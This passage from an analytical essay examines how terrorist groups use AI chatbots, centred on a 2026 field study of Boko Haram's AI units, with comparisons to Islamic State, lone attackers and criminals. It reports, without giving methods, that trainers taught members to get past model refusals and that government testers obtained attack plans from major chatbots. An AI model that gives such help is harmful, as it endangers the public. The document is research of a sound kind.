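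Attacks by hierarchical groups caused 1.93 times as many casualties on the first measure and 2.87 times as many on the stricter one. The first result is uncertain because its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.2, which includes no difference. It is also not even marginally significant when al-Qaeda and its affiliates are excluded. The stricter measure gives an interval from about 1.8 to 4.5, and the result persists when al-Qaeda is excluded, but it may reflect an effect of nationalism. The 19,000 attacks also came from only 55 organisations, which is a small sample for comparing structures.

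The median attack shows the opposite pattern. Before any adjustment, it killed or injured one person for groups classed as hierarchical on the first measure, compared with two for other groups. The higher average comes from a minority of very damaging attacks. This fits the idea that hierarchy matters most for operations that need a lot of coordination. But running schools and clinics also requires money and popular support, which could make a group more dangerous whatever its structure.

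Heger and colleagues also traced how ETA's structure changed. In 1961 a single cell carried out the group's first violent action without approval from the others. It injured nobody, but the Spanish state arrested over 100 members and drove another 100 into exile. After a faction called ETA(m) took control in the 1970s, it set up separate offices for finance, intelligence and other functions. ETA killed about seven people a year between 1968 and 1977, and about 81 a year between 1978 and 1980. However, the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975 and Spain became a democracy in the same period, so the increase cannot be attributed to the new structure alone.

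Other studies find a similar link using different measures. Kilberg's doctoral thesis covered 254 groups and found that centralised ones were more lethal, according to Carleton University's *Carleton PhD Student Finds a Way to Combat Terrorism* (2011). START, a terrorism research consortium, examined 280 violent extremist organisations active between 2008 and 2017. Its *Formalization within a terrorist group increases capacity for lethal violence* reports that groups that used uniforms to mark status and length of service were more lethal than groups without them. But members can wear uniforms openly only where the police are weak or absent, and a group that controls territory has many other advantages.

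Size is another possible explanation. Large groups tend to be more hierarchical and can also put more people into an attack. *Group structure and intergroup relations in global terror networks* combined data on groups' structures and alliances, and found that a group's size and the reach of its network had the main effects on lethality, sometimes combined with a decentralised structure. Together, the studies make it unlikely that hierarchy is a serious handicap to violence, but they do not establish that it causes more deaths.

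Casualties are also a poor measure of whether members follow instructions, because leaders sometimes want fewer casualties. *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) found that militant groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region became much less selective in their violence when drone strikes weakened their leadership. It attributes this to leaders having restrained members who already had reasons to attack civilians. ETA's leadership showed similar control when it declared a ceasefire in 1998, and the following year passed without a death.

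### What an order adds to advice

A hierarchy delays and distorts advice, but its main advantage is that it can make people act. Suppose a group has twenty local units, and somebody in one of them gets a useful answer from an AI. In a market group, the other nineteen may never hear of it or may ignore it. A bureaucracy can order all twenty to use it. If each unit has a 66 percent chance of receiving the instruction correctly, about thirteen will. If the chance is only 24 percent, about five will, which is still more than the one unit that first got the answer.

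A chain of command spreads bad advice just as effectively as good advice. If the AI is wrong, the error affects one unit in a loose network but thirteen in a bureaucracy. Somebody therefore has to judge the advice before it becomes an order. The person with the authority to give the order is often not the best judge, a problem Asahara had at Aum Shinrikyo even without AI.

Hierarchies are also better at keeping what they learn. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011) note in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership* that hierarchies have procedures for promoting and replacing people, which may help them survive the loss of a leader. These procedures can also preserve lessons. In a hierarchy, unlike in a market group, maintaining the motorcycles can be one member's job. The next person in that job can inherit the notes, and the commander can insist that somebody reads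 them.

But a hierarchy can lose a great deal at once. In March 1992 police captured ETA's leaders at Bidart, in south-west France, and Heger and colleagues attribute a drop in the group's attacks after mid-1992 to the arrests. A group that lets only one specialist consult the AI runs a similar risk. The next specialist can ask the same model the same questions, but has to relearn which answers worked in the field.

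## What did Boko Haram do with AI chatbots?

Both factions of Boko Haram gave AI to commanders and small specialist teams and kept it from ordinary fighters. Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at Cambridge University, learned this from former members. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published her report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* (a quote from a former commander), on 10 July 2026. Small Wars Journal counts the report among the first in-depth field studies of how an active terrorist organisation has adopted the most advanced AI models.

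Until then, researchers mostly had to infer the group's use of AI from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Those traces suggested that the group was doing very little with AI. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Its example was a report that one faction was using AI to edit videos and written messages.

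### Who Juelich interviewed, and when

Boko Haram launched its insurgency in north-east Nigeria in 2009, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The group has since split into two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and a faction outside that network usually known as JAS.

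Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. She told France 24 that the interviews were possible because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and that it still took a lot of trust-building before people would talk. Nobody has a list of former members from which to draw a random sample, so researchers have to rely on personal contacts, and the people Juelich reached may differ from other former members.

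*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews with former members to summer 2025 and early 2026. These dates should be reliable, since Juelich conducted the interviews. Small Wars Journal gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 dates the latest to mid-2025. The earlier dates are probably those of the period the interviews cover, which Juelich gives as 2023 to early or mid-2025 in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026). Most of the AI use took place in 2024, according to ASIS International, so the former members were mostly recalling events from a year or two earlier, and AI models that companies have since replaced.

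### Trainers, AI units and restricted access

Foreign operatives taught ISWAP to use AI. Former members told Juelich that these trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, came to the faction's camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. HSToday reports that one session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and kept helping after they left. Different jihadist contacts trained JAS.

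The lessons covered how to prompt a model and how to deal with refusals. The former members named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They said the models sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks, but the safeguards did not reliably stop trained users.

Both factions then set up units to do this work full-time. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. The units worked behind the front line, where they questioned the models, turned the replies into advice for commanders and trained other members. They also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Juelich told the news agency AFP that this went well beyond a few commanders discovering chatbots for themselves (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

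Only commanders of middle rank and above could use the models. Everyone else had to send questions up to a commander or an AI unit and wait for the answer. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that the leaders rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers with such capable tools.

This resembles the centralised arrangement in Garicano's model of hierarchy. It also fits the suggestion, based on Shapiro's work, that leaders may restrict AI to keep control of their subordinates. But Boko Haram already had similar rules about phones and the internet, so its leaders may simply have extended those rules to AI.

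### What the former members said AI did for them

The group used AI before, during and after operations, as what Juelich calls a "24/7 operational assistant". Members asked about logistics, security, tactics and equipment, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong and how to improve. Much of this was troubleshooting that any organisation does. Some of it concerned weapons, and former members said the group's weapons had improved too.

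The clearest tactical claim is about the size of attacking forces. A former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20, and it came to use smaller, better-coordinated units.

It is difficult to tell how much of this change was due to AI. Losing 30 percent of a force is a strong reason to reconsider, and experienced commanders might have reached the same conclusion without a chatbot. Fewer deaths would not prove that the new tactic was better, because a force of 20 cannot lose 60 men. Judging the advice would require knowing how often the small units achieved what the large ones had been sent to do.

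According to Juelich, Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from the Nigerian army, and some of it is unfamiliar to members. They used to ask contacts in the jihadist network about it and wait for a reply or a visit from a trainer. Now commanders ask an AI model and get an answer at once. The group already had expert advisers, so in these cases the benefit was mainly speed. A group without such contacts might gain more from the same answer, if it had anyone who could use it.

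Fighters can also die while turning advice into skill. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around towns and its bases, and ISWAP wanted to cross them by motorcycle. The Decoder reports that the faction used AI to work out how to copy jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich says the trenches then stopped being an obstacle.

The idea for the jump came from the film, and AI helped explain it. The riders still had to learn the skill by practising, and most of the known attempts ended in death. ISWAP apparently accepted losses that a professional stunt team would not. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier for an organisation willing to sacrifice members while they learn, at least when a few successes are enough. It would have been a stronger barrier if the group had needed every rider to succeed, or if each failure had destroyed something it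 could not replace.

### From question to practice

Boko Haram had an arrangement for each of the six steps that advice has to pass through. People trained by outsiders asked the questions, which should have spared the group some of the trouble that Active Site's novices had with theirs. But if a foot soldier had the problem, the trained user had to rely on what the soldier had thought to report.

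Using the chatbots required equipment, an internet connection and money for subscriptions, and outside supporters provided much of this. Language does not seem to have been a serious difficulty. Juelich says members apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic, and when she checked how well models handled Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, the scores were fairly high. One interviewee told her that people could also ask questions by voice.

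Judging the answers was harder. Former members knew that the models sometimes gave false information, and one said that "sometimes we still have to supplement with our brain". They also described experiments that killed people who were following AI's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. The group may not have known either, which would have made it hard to learn from the accidents.

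The AI units' job included passing on the advice. Because commanders could also use the models, some questions went only one level up and the answers one level down. If each handover preserved 90 percent of the meaning, 81 percent would remain after two handovers, compared with 66 percent after four, but nobody has measured the actual losses in Boko Haram.

Juelich said that some of the problems she found, such as false answers and suspended accounts, were technical rather than organisational. That might mean that little of the advice was lost as it was passed on, though commanders and specialists are poorly placed to notice such losses. A commander knows what he told his men to do, and may blame them if they do something else. A foot soldier who received a confused instruction would be a better witness.

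Commanders could follow the advice to use smaller units by giving an order, but the motorcycle jump it recommended took practice, and people died attempting it. Boko Haram's leaders could impose both changes. A loose network might have adopted smaller units if local leaders liked the idea, but would have found it harder to make people keep attempting a jump that had killed others.

To keep what it learned, the group had units with permanent jobs, accounts and trainees. HSToday points out that this makes the group's ability to use AI more durable than any one member's knowledge. A unit could lose a trained user and still have others who knew the work. The reviews after attacks suggest that the units had the opportunity to record which advice had worked in the field, but not that they did so.

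### Why Boko Haram could use the advice

Teachers from other groups brought the method to Boko Haram, as they had with suicide bombing. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spread through the same channels that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. Zenn (2018), in *Boko Haram Beyond the Headlines*, recounts that officials and researchers in West Africa recognised early on that the group had built ties with foreign jihadist networks, while some analysts still denied that it was receiving training, money and weapons from them.

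Both factions had teachers, but chatbots are not necessarily hard to use. The trainers also brought equipment, accounts and experience of dealing with refusals, and their support may have reassured leaders that the technology was worth the trouble. Some members might have learned to ask ordinary questions just as well on their own. Juelich's interviews show that training and use occurred together, but not how much the group would have done without the training.

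The case also fits Cohen and Levinthal's emphasis on prior knowledge. The technical specialists among Juelich's interviewees had worked on similar problems before, and the commanders who asked about tactics had combat experience. Former members told her that the main limit on their use of AI was a shortage of people with technical expertise and skill in using the models. If AI had fully substituted for expertise, they would have had less reason to complain of lacking it.

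The evidence for adoption-capacity theory is mixed. As the theory predicts, money was not much of an obstacle, and the factions treated AI as requiring changes in who did what. But they made those changes quickly, which the theory would not predict for an organisation about twenty years old. This may be because the new units did not threaten anyone. Commanders kept their authority and gained a source of advice that their subordinates could not use, so they had less reason to resist than Fatah's veterans had.

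The factions were also used to having specialists. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that their offensives in 2025 usually followed espionage, which was evolving rapidly with new technologies. A team that asks AI models questions is a modest addition to an organisation that already collects information and plans attacks around it. But ISS describes the factions in 2025, after the AI units had formed, so its account does not prove that the intelligence network came first.

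Circumstances seem to matter as well as structure, judging by a rough comparison with al-Shabaab, the jihadist group in Somalia. The terrorism scholar Tricia Bacon told Byman and Juelich that al-Shabaab seems somewhat behind Boko Haram in using AI. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet. It is also trying to spread drone skills some members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon thinks any organisation would struggle to absorb two technologies at once. Like Boko Haram, al-Shabaab is an old, well-organised group with foreign teachers, so those features alone cannot explain Boko Haram's progress. ISWAP was able to gather dozens of leaders for a lesson, which would be very dangerous under frequent air strikes. But Bacon acknowledged that she does not know everything al-Shabaab is doing, and outsiders had underestimated Boko Haram before Juelich's interviews.

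### How strong is the evidence?

Juelich's interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram used AI and organised itself to do so. Members of two rival factions described similar units. They also volunteered unflattering details, such as false answers and fatal experiments, which people who only wanted to boast would probably have left out. Juelich spoke to each person twice on average, which gave some opportunity to check earlier statements.

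These accounts are much weaker evidence of how much AI helped. They rely entirely on what people remembered and chose to say, and Active Site's trial gave reason to doubt people's own impressions of how much AI helps. A fighter who remembers a chatbot's advice and a successful attack can easily conclude that the advice helped, but has no way of knowing how the attack would have gone without it.

Leaving an armed group may also affect what people say about it. HumAngle's *Seeking Redemption, Spurring Terror* examines whether Boko Haram's deserters want redemption or are only trying to survive. Someone who hopes for a new life may play down his own part in the violence, for example by crediting a machine with the group's ideas. Others may exaggerate their knowledge to seem important. Members who stayed might describe the AI units differently, either as more useful than the deserters thought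 or as an expensive nuisance.

According to HSToday, Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage from the report saying that several improvements together had enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This passage compares several improvements with one, and does not compare a group that has AI with the same group using manuals, foreign advisers and its own experience.

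Attack records cannot provide that comparison either. Samuel (2025), in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, counted more than 300 incidents across north-east Nigeria and the Lake Chad Basin in the first half of 2025, and reported that ISWAP had overrun at least 16 military bases. The timing is consistent with AI having helped, because this came soon after most of the reported AI use. But Samuel's study is largely about the limits of Nigeria's military response, and ISS emphasises the factions' spies. Foreign operatives had also been passing on other skills. Any of these could have led to more attacks without AI.

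A better test would compare commanders who received AI training with similar commanders who did not. If the trained commanders began to do better than the others only after their training, AI would be a more plausible cause. Even then, the faction chose whom to train and probably chose its ablest people. The test would also require dated records of who attended and how each commander's operations went, which former members can't reconstruct reliably from memory.

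It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other groups. Juelich's report describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable violent groups outside state control, and the group had an international network to train and equip it. She argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because Islamic State spreads technical skills across its branches. That inference is reasonable, but it only concerns groups backed by Islamic State, and a small gang or an isolated insurgency would have no such backing.

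### How companies and other researchers responded

AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since the period Juelich studied. In *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), OpenAI said that its models are designed to refuse requests for help with violence, and that it can disable accounts and work with the police. Anthropic described automated safeguards and teams that look for dangerous users. In the quoted statements, the companies explain how they handle misuse in general, but neither confirm nor dispute the former members' accounts.

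The companies' objection about dates is fair, since none of Juelich's evidence concerns the models of late 2026. She accepts that some safeguards have improved, but replies that people can still get round those of the latest models and that protection varies between companies. Her December article cites a report of 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These tests support her view that safeguards can still fail, but they don't show whether an armed group could carry out such a plan. Newer models may also give better advice when they do answer.

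Other specialists mostly found the study credible but interpreted it cautiously. Graig Klein, who researches terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) reports his view that AI is a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective but doesn't create new forms of terrorism. The former members described something similar. His view also implies that how much a group benefits from AI depends on what it can already do.

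Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said that the study matched her own research, in which terrorists used AI more for practical help than for futuristic weapons. But she called such interviews "not perfect" on their own and said they would be far more valuable alongside what intelligence agencies and AI companies know. She has proposed a centre where the two could share that information securely. For Boko Haram, researchers could check the former members' memories against company records of when the accounts were active and what people asked. The records would not show what people did with the answers, so researchers would still need witnesses.

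## How far have other terrorists used AI advice?

Outside Nigeria, the terrorist organisations known to use AI have mostly used it for propaganda, and most people known to have asked it for help with an attack acted alone. Either few other organisations want advice from AI, or outsiders see only what groups publish and what police find on suspects' phones.

### Groups and propaganda

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, according to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. They made images and religious chants, and used chatbots to translate text. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* describes an early analysis of 5,000 AI-generated items from extremist channels, and concludes that AI was chiefly helping people produce material faster. CSIS cites reports that Islamic State's Afghan branch has run AI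 courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, and that an al-Qaeda-affiliated group offered AI workshops.

Terrorists' use of AI seems to have had modest results. Wells cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025, in which only about 2 percent of their posts on X contained AI-generated content. He found little evidence that AI had greatly increased the amount of terrorist material online or made it more persuasive.

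Others see a much bigger change. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study by MEMRI, an organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media. MEMRI collected three years of findings on groups including Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hizballah and Hamas, and found that they had explored AI for attack strategies, posters, music videos and audio versions of old texts. This is good evidence that many groups have tried AI, but not that they depend on it for any of these purposes.

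There is little public evidence that other organisations have used AI in their operations. The most specific claim concerns JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Africa's Sahel. Two researchers inferred from improvements in its drones that it might be using open-source AI models to modify them. Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before accepting this. Their caution seems right, because skilled members or foreign teachers could have made the same improvements.

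Supporters who belong to no formal group also exchange advice. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that two researchers at Moonshot, which counters online threats, found extremist channels devoted to AI, where people shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In the Islamic State discussions that Broekaert and Clarke read, people proposed operational uses more often than they showed results.

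### Individuals and attacks

The number of attackers and plotters known to have used AI rose in 2025. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) drew on their own database of cases and found that people used AI in three ways: to learn, to make pictures of the attack they were planning, and to refine their tactics in conversation.

In January 2025 a man who had used generative AI in his planning died by suicide in Las Vegas when his vehicle exploded. In May a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using ChatGPT to help write a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. Wells concludes that AI did not appear to provide anything in any of these cases that would have been difficult to get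 another way. He adds that at least two of them may not have been terrorism.

Whether AI helped more than a web search would have must be judged differently in each case. The Las Vegas attacker used AI for research, and nothing public suggests that a search engine would have failed him. A search engine could not have drafted the Finnish boy's manifesto, but he could have written one himself, and he did not need one to carry out a stabbing. In New York, the evidence of AI's role is the suspect's own statement, and someone under arrest may have reasons to shift some of the blame to AI. Active Site's trial showed that even people without such a motive can misjudge how much AI has helped them.

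Two other cases are no clearer about whether AI advice helped. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter over plans to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. He had not tried to act on the answers, so the case cannot show whether they were useful to him. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, Indian investigators alleged that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had learned about bomb-making from YouTube and ChatGPT. CSIS's account of the allegation does not separate what he learned from each.

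Chatbots may have affected some attackers' wish to act more than their ability. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow after discussing his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. GNET argues that ordinary chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing the conversation. It examines the Las Vegas and Pirkkala cases and others, including a 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Such encouragement could increase the number of attackers without making any of them more capable, so it is a separate danger from violent people getting useful advice.

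Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) tested 27 AI models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. The organisation judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Wells could still be right about the known attackers, because they may have been unable to apply such help or may never have asked for it. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, worries more that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can coach a user. The test used single questions, so it did not measure the value of coaching.

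### What the case tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks incidents. On 1 July 2026 its tracker listed more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A case qualifies if AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. This would exclude cases where AI only helped with propaganda, but could include a school shooting with no political aim. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) quotes slightly different wording from Hadley, which requires the assistance to have been "in a real plot or attack". This suggests that a plot stopped by the police can still count.

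Neither wording requires the AI to have made a difference. The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where AI played some part, and the attackers might have killed as many people without it. We can also learn little about organisations from the total. It came out nine days before Juelich's study of Boko Haram, and a large organisation that has used AI for years could appear in it as one case or not at all.

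Counts of terrorists who have used AI can vary widely depending on what qualifies as use. MEMRI's examples of AI use include the New Orleans attack of January 2025, in which an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke mention that he scouted the area beforehand with smart glasses. Smart glasses may include AI, but using them to film a street does not involve taking its advice. A count of attackers who owned an AI product would include many people who never asked it anything about violence.

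### Why terrorists might be slow to use AI

Sceptics draw on the idea of an affordance, which is what a thing allows a particular user to do. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term to describe animals and their surroundings. A tree can be food, a hiding place or a lookout, depending on the animal. A chatbot that saves an office worker hours of writing may do little for a commander whose main problem is a shortage of fuel. A tool can also have false affordances, which it seems to offer but does not, as when a chatbot gives a confident but wrong answer about how to repair an engine.

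How much a chatbot helps a violent group depends on what it can do, how easily the group can use it and what the group achieves as a result. Chatbots mostly make existing work faster, and they are easy to use where there is a reliable internet connection. Their effect on what a group achieves is the most doubtful, because a group that produces ten times as many posters still has to find people who will look at them.

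Terrorist organisations also have good reasons to be cautious about new methods. A failed experiment can waste money, embarrass the group and lead the police to its members. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. The Council of Europe also finds that many attacks in Europe are low-tech, although technology is important in preparing and publicising them. If existing methods already achieve what a group wants, better advice is less useful to it. In a 2026 working paper, the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI and suggested that they had no operational need for it.

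That reasoning is weaker for struggling groups, which have more reason to look for advice. Existing tools may also be good enough for killing people but not for keeping accounts, translating or diagnosing a broken radio. Boko Haram often used AI for everyday problems like these.

Fear of surveillance is a more serious obstacle. In August 2023 a pro-Islamic State media outlet published an article on using ChatGPT safely, and Broekaert and Clarke found supporters worrying that AI companies would report their questions to the police. Companies do sometimes notice dangerous users. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs before the shooting, but failed to act on them properly. Surveillance probably deters people from asking about attacks more than from making posters, which would help explain why outsiders have seen much more propaganda than questions about attacks. But it also gives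 people who ask about attacks a reason to hide it, and outsiders would see the same pattern if they were hiding it well.

Some jihadists also object to AI on religious grounds. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Others questioned whether it was acceptable to use tools that unbelievers had trained on their own data. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on making images of living beings. In June 2025, however, the Afghan branch's magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, described AI as a personal duty for every Muslim. It soon withdrew the claim, and some researchers attribute the withdrawal to ridicule from other jihadists.

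The researchers Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace say that a group that relies on AI may lose legitimacy with its supporters, and that its messages may seem less authentic. For a movement whose authority rests on scripture and respected scholars, a machine is a poor source of religious guidance. Broekaert and Clarke, for example, ran detection software on a passage in *Voice of Khorasan* that urged readers to learn about AI, and the software classed it as entirely AI-generated. Far-right extremists have a different objection, as they tend to distrust technology companies.

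These objections apply much more to preaching than to practical advice. A commander can use a chatbot to schedule deliveries without telling anyone in the camp, and fighters can test a suggested motorcycle repair by seeing whether the motorcycle starts. Broekaert and Clarke note that jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral, even when their enemies made it. The former Boko Haram commander who said that God had helped the group, and so would AI, evidently saw no conflict between using AI and his faith. Religious doubts may therefore explain why AI-generated preachers are rare, but they cannot explain a lack of operational use.

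### How the Islamic State takes up new technology

Broekaert and Clarke base their forecast on how Islamic State has adopted technologies in the past. Fighters or online supporters usually try a new method first. If it works, the organisation's official media endorse and spread it. Islamic State's car bombs and drones improved through trial and error, but the gains were fragile. By the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the car bombs had become worse, mainly because so many of the engineers who made them were dead.

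Broekaert and Clarke think the organisation is still near the start of this process with AI. Supporters are experimenting, and *Voice of Khorasan* has endorsed AI for harmless-sounding purposes such as finding ideas for a modest fashion business. It has not publicly discussed using AI to plan attacks. They expect further progress to be gradual, but warn that small savings of time and effort can add up.

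Boko Haram does not fit this order of events, because its leaders were among the first to learn, from foreign trainers. The difference could be real, since an organisation that holds territory can arrange lessons more easily than scattered supporters. But it could also come from where researchers look. Those who watch public channels will see supporters experimenting first, because commanders do not experiment in public.

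### What outsiders cannot see

Most research on terrorists and AI relies on propaganda, online forums and court cases. Broekaert and Clarke's study of Islamic State supporters covered open channels in five languages on the group's main chat server, but not private conversations. Many foiled plots never become public, and investigators often hold back details of those that do. None of these sources would reveal a small team in a camp using AI on a laptop to answer commanders' questions.

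Few AI-assisted plots are known, but because visibility is poor, there could be many hidden ones or hardly any. Broekaert and Clarke therefore go too far when they say that the small number of known plots reflects limited visibility rather than a lack of plots.

Juelich's July 2026 report on Boko Haram showed how badly online monitoring can miss an organisation's activity. Suppose a researcher puts the probability that another group is using AI advice at 50 percent, and that a group doing so would escape public notice 80 percent of the time. Finding no trace of such use would then lower the probability only to about 44 percent (0.8/1.8). The 80 percent figure is invented, but it shows why a lack of online evidence should not be very reassuring.

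At least one terrorist organisation uses AI for operations. That is a reason to be less sure that few others do, especially among groups that share trainers with Boko Haram. But we can't tell from one organisation how common the practice is, and al-Shabaab seems to be further behind.

Juelich's interviews did not measure whether AI has made terrorists more effective, so they should move a sceptic much less on that question. Wells argued in 2025 that it was hard to call the impact transformative, and Small Wars Journal reads her report as evidence that AI may so far have given groups only some help with planning and troubleshooting. The sceptics seem to have underestimated how much terrorists use AI, but they may still be right that it has made little difference.

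Past predictions do not settle the matter either, because some overestimated terrorists' use of new technology and others underestimated it. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes, yet no one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation since. The terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits that he and many others dismissed early concerns about drones because they imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military models. Islamic State used small commercial ones instead. If the same thing happens with AI, the important uses will be cheap, ordinary and easy for experts to overlook.

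### Why more AI cases may not mean more effective attacks

As everyday use of chatbots grows, more attackers will have used them, whether or not the chatbots helped. Wells therefore expects AI to turn up more often in investigations, particularly because many people now use chatbots instead of search engines. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told Inquirer that he expects more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI alone will make them more successful.

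Suppose a region has 100 plots a year, of which 30 lead to an attack. If 10 percent of plotters use chatbots, about three of the attacks will involve AI. If 70 percent use them a few years later, about 21 will. A tracker of attacks involving AI would show a sevenfold rise, even if the chatbots made no difference to any plotter. The count might rise even faster if police checked suspects' chat histories more thoroughly, since these are easier to find than evidence of what someone read in a library.

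Totals of attacks and deaths are no better as a guide to whether AI helps terrorists. The European Union had 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to ASIS International, even though Broekaert and Webber saw AI use rise in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports that deaths from terrorism in 2025 fell by 28 percent worldwide but rose by 280 percent in Western countries. Taken alone, these two figures would support opposite conclusions about AI's effect. The index behind both figures attributes the Western increase to youth radicalisation, political polarisation and rising antisemitism, and wars and police work also affect the totals.

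### What would show a real effect

To find out whether AI makes plots more likely to lead to attacks, researchers would need to know how many plotters did not use it, which a list of AI cases does not show. They could then compare the two kinds of plot, as Hegghammer did for plots with and without veterans of foreign wars. Even a fair comparison would need many cases. If half of the plots without AI led to an attack and 60 percent of those with it did, a study would need nearly 400 plots of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the European Union's 2025 rate, collecting that many would take over 17 years. If AI doubled the share of plots that led to an attack from 25 to 50 percent, about 60 plots of each kind would be enough.

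The comparison could still mislead, because people who turn to a chatbot may be beginners with nobody else to ask. Their inexperience and isolation may make their plots fail more often, which would hide any help the chatbot gave them. Researchers would have to match plotters by age, experience, contacts and goals.

Why plots fail could be more informative than how many succeed. CSIS lists stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft and logistical incompetence among the common causes of failure. If AI gives good technical advice, failures from technical mistakes should become rarer among its users, while failures from panic or a tip-off to the police should stay about as common. A fall in every kind of failure would suggest some other cause, such as weaker policing.

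Individual cases can also provide strong evidence if the records are complete. A suspect's search history might show weeks of failed attempts at a problem, then a chatbot's answer, then success within a day or two. Investigators would have to check that nobody else had helped and that the answer was not on a page the suspect had already read. For an organisation, the equivalent would be a dated question from an AI unit, a matching order to fighters and a change in the field that units without the advice did not make.

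## Do criminal groups take up AI advice more readily?

In September 2025 Wells concluded that organised criminals had adopted generative AI faster than terrorists, and with clearer results. Criminals were using it to defraud people and companies with cloned voices and faked video, to make false identity documents, and to produce sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Terrorists had tried AI but rarely built on their experiments.

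Wells calls the comparison inexact, and it may exaggerate the gap between criminals and terrorists. He compared examples rather than rates, and there are far more criminals than terrorists. If 1 percent of 100,000 fraudsters and 10 percent of 1,000 terrorists used AI, outsiders could notice 1,000 fraudsters but only 100 terrorists, even though the terrorists had adopted it more readily. Fraud victims also complain to their banks and the police, which makes criminal use easier to detect. And Wells wrote before Juelich's report revealed Boko Haram's AI units. But the larger number of criminals does not by itself explain why terrorists dropped several of their experiments while criminals kept using AI for fraud.

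Criminals may take up AI advice more quickly for four reasons: they soon find out whether a new method makes money, they have fewer beliefs that forbid a technology, they can buy tools and services from one another, and they already do much of their work on computers. How well these reasons hold depends on what criminals actually get from AI, which researchers can partly see on offenders' online forums.

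### What ordinary offenders gain

The largest study of those forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched for AI-related words in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. A later update to July 2026 brought the total to 175,290.

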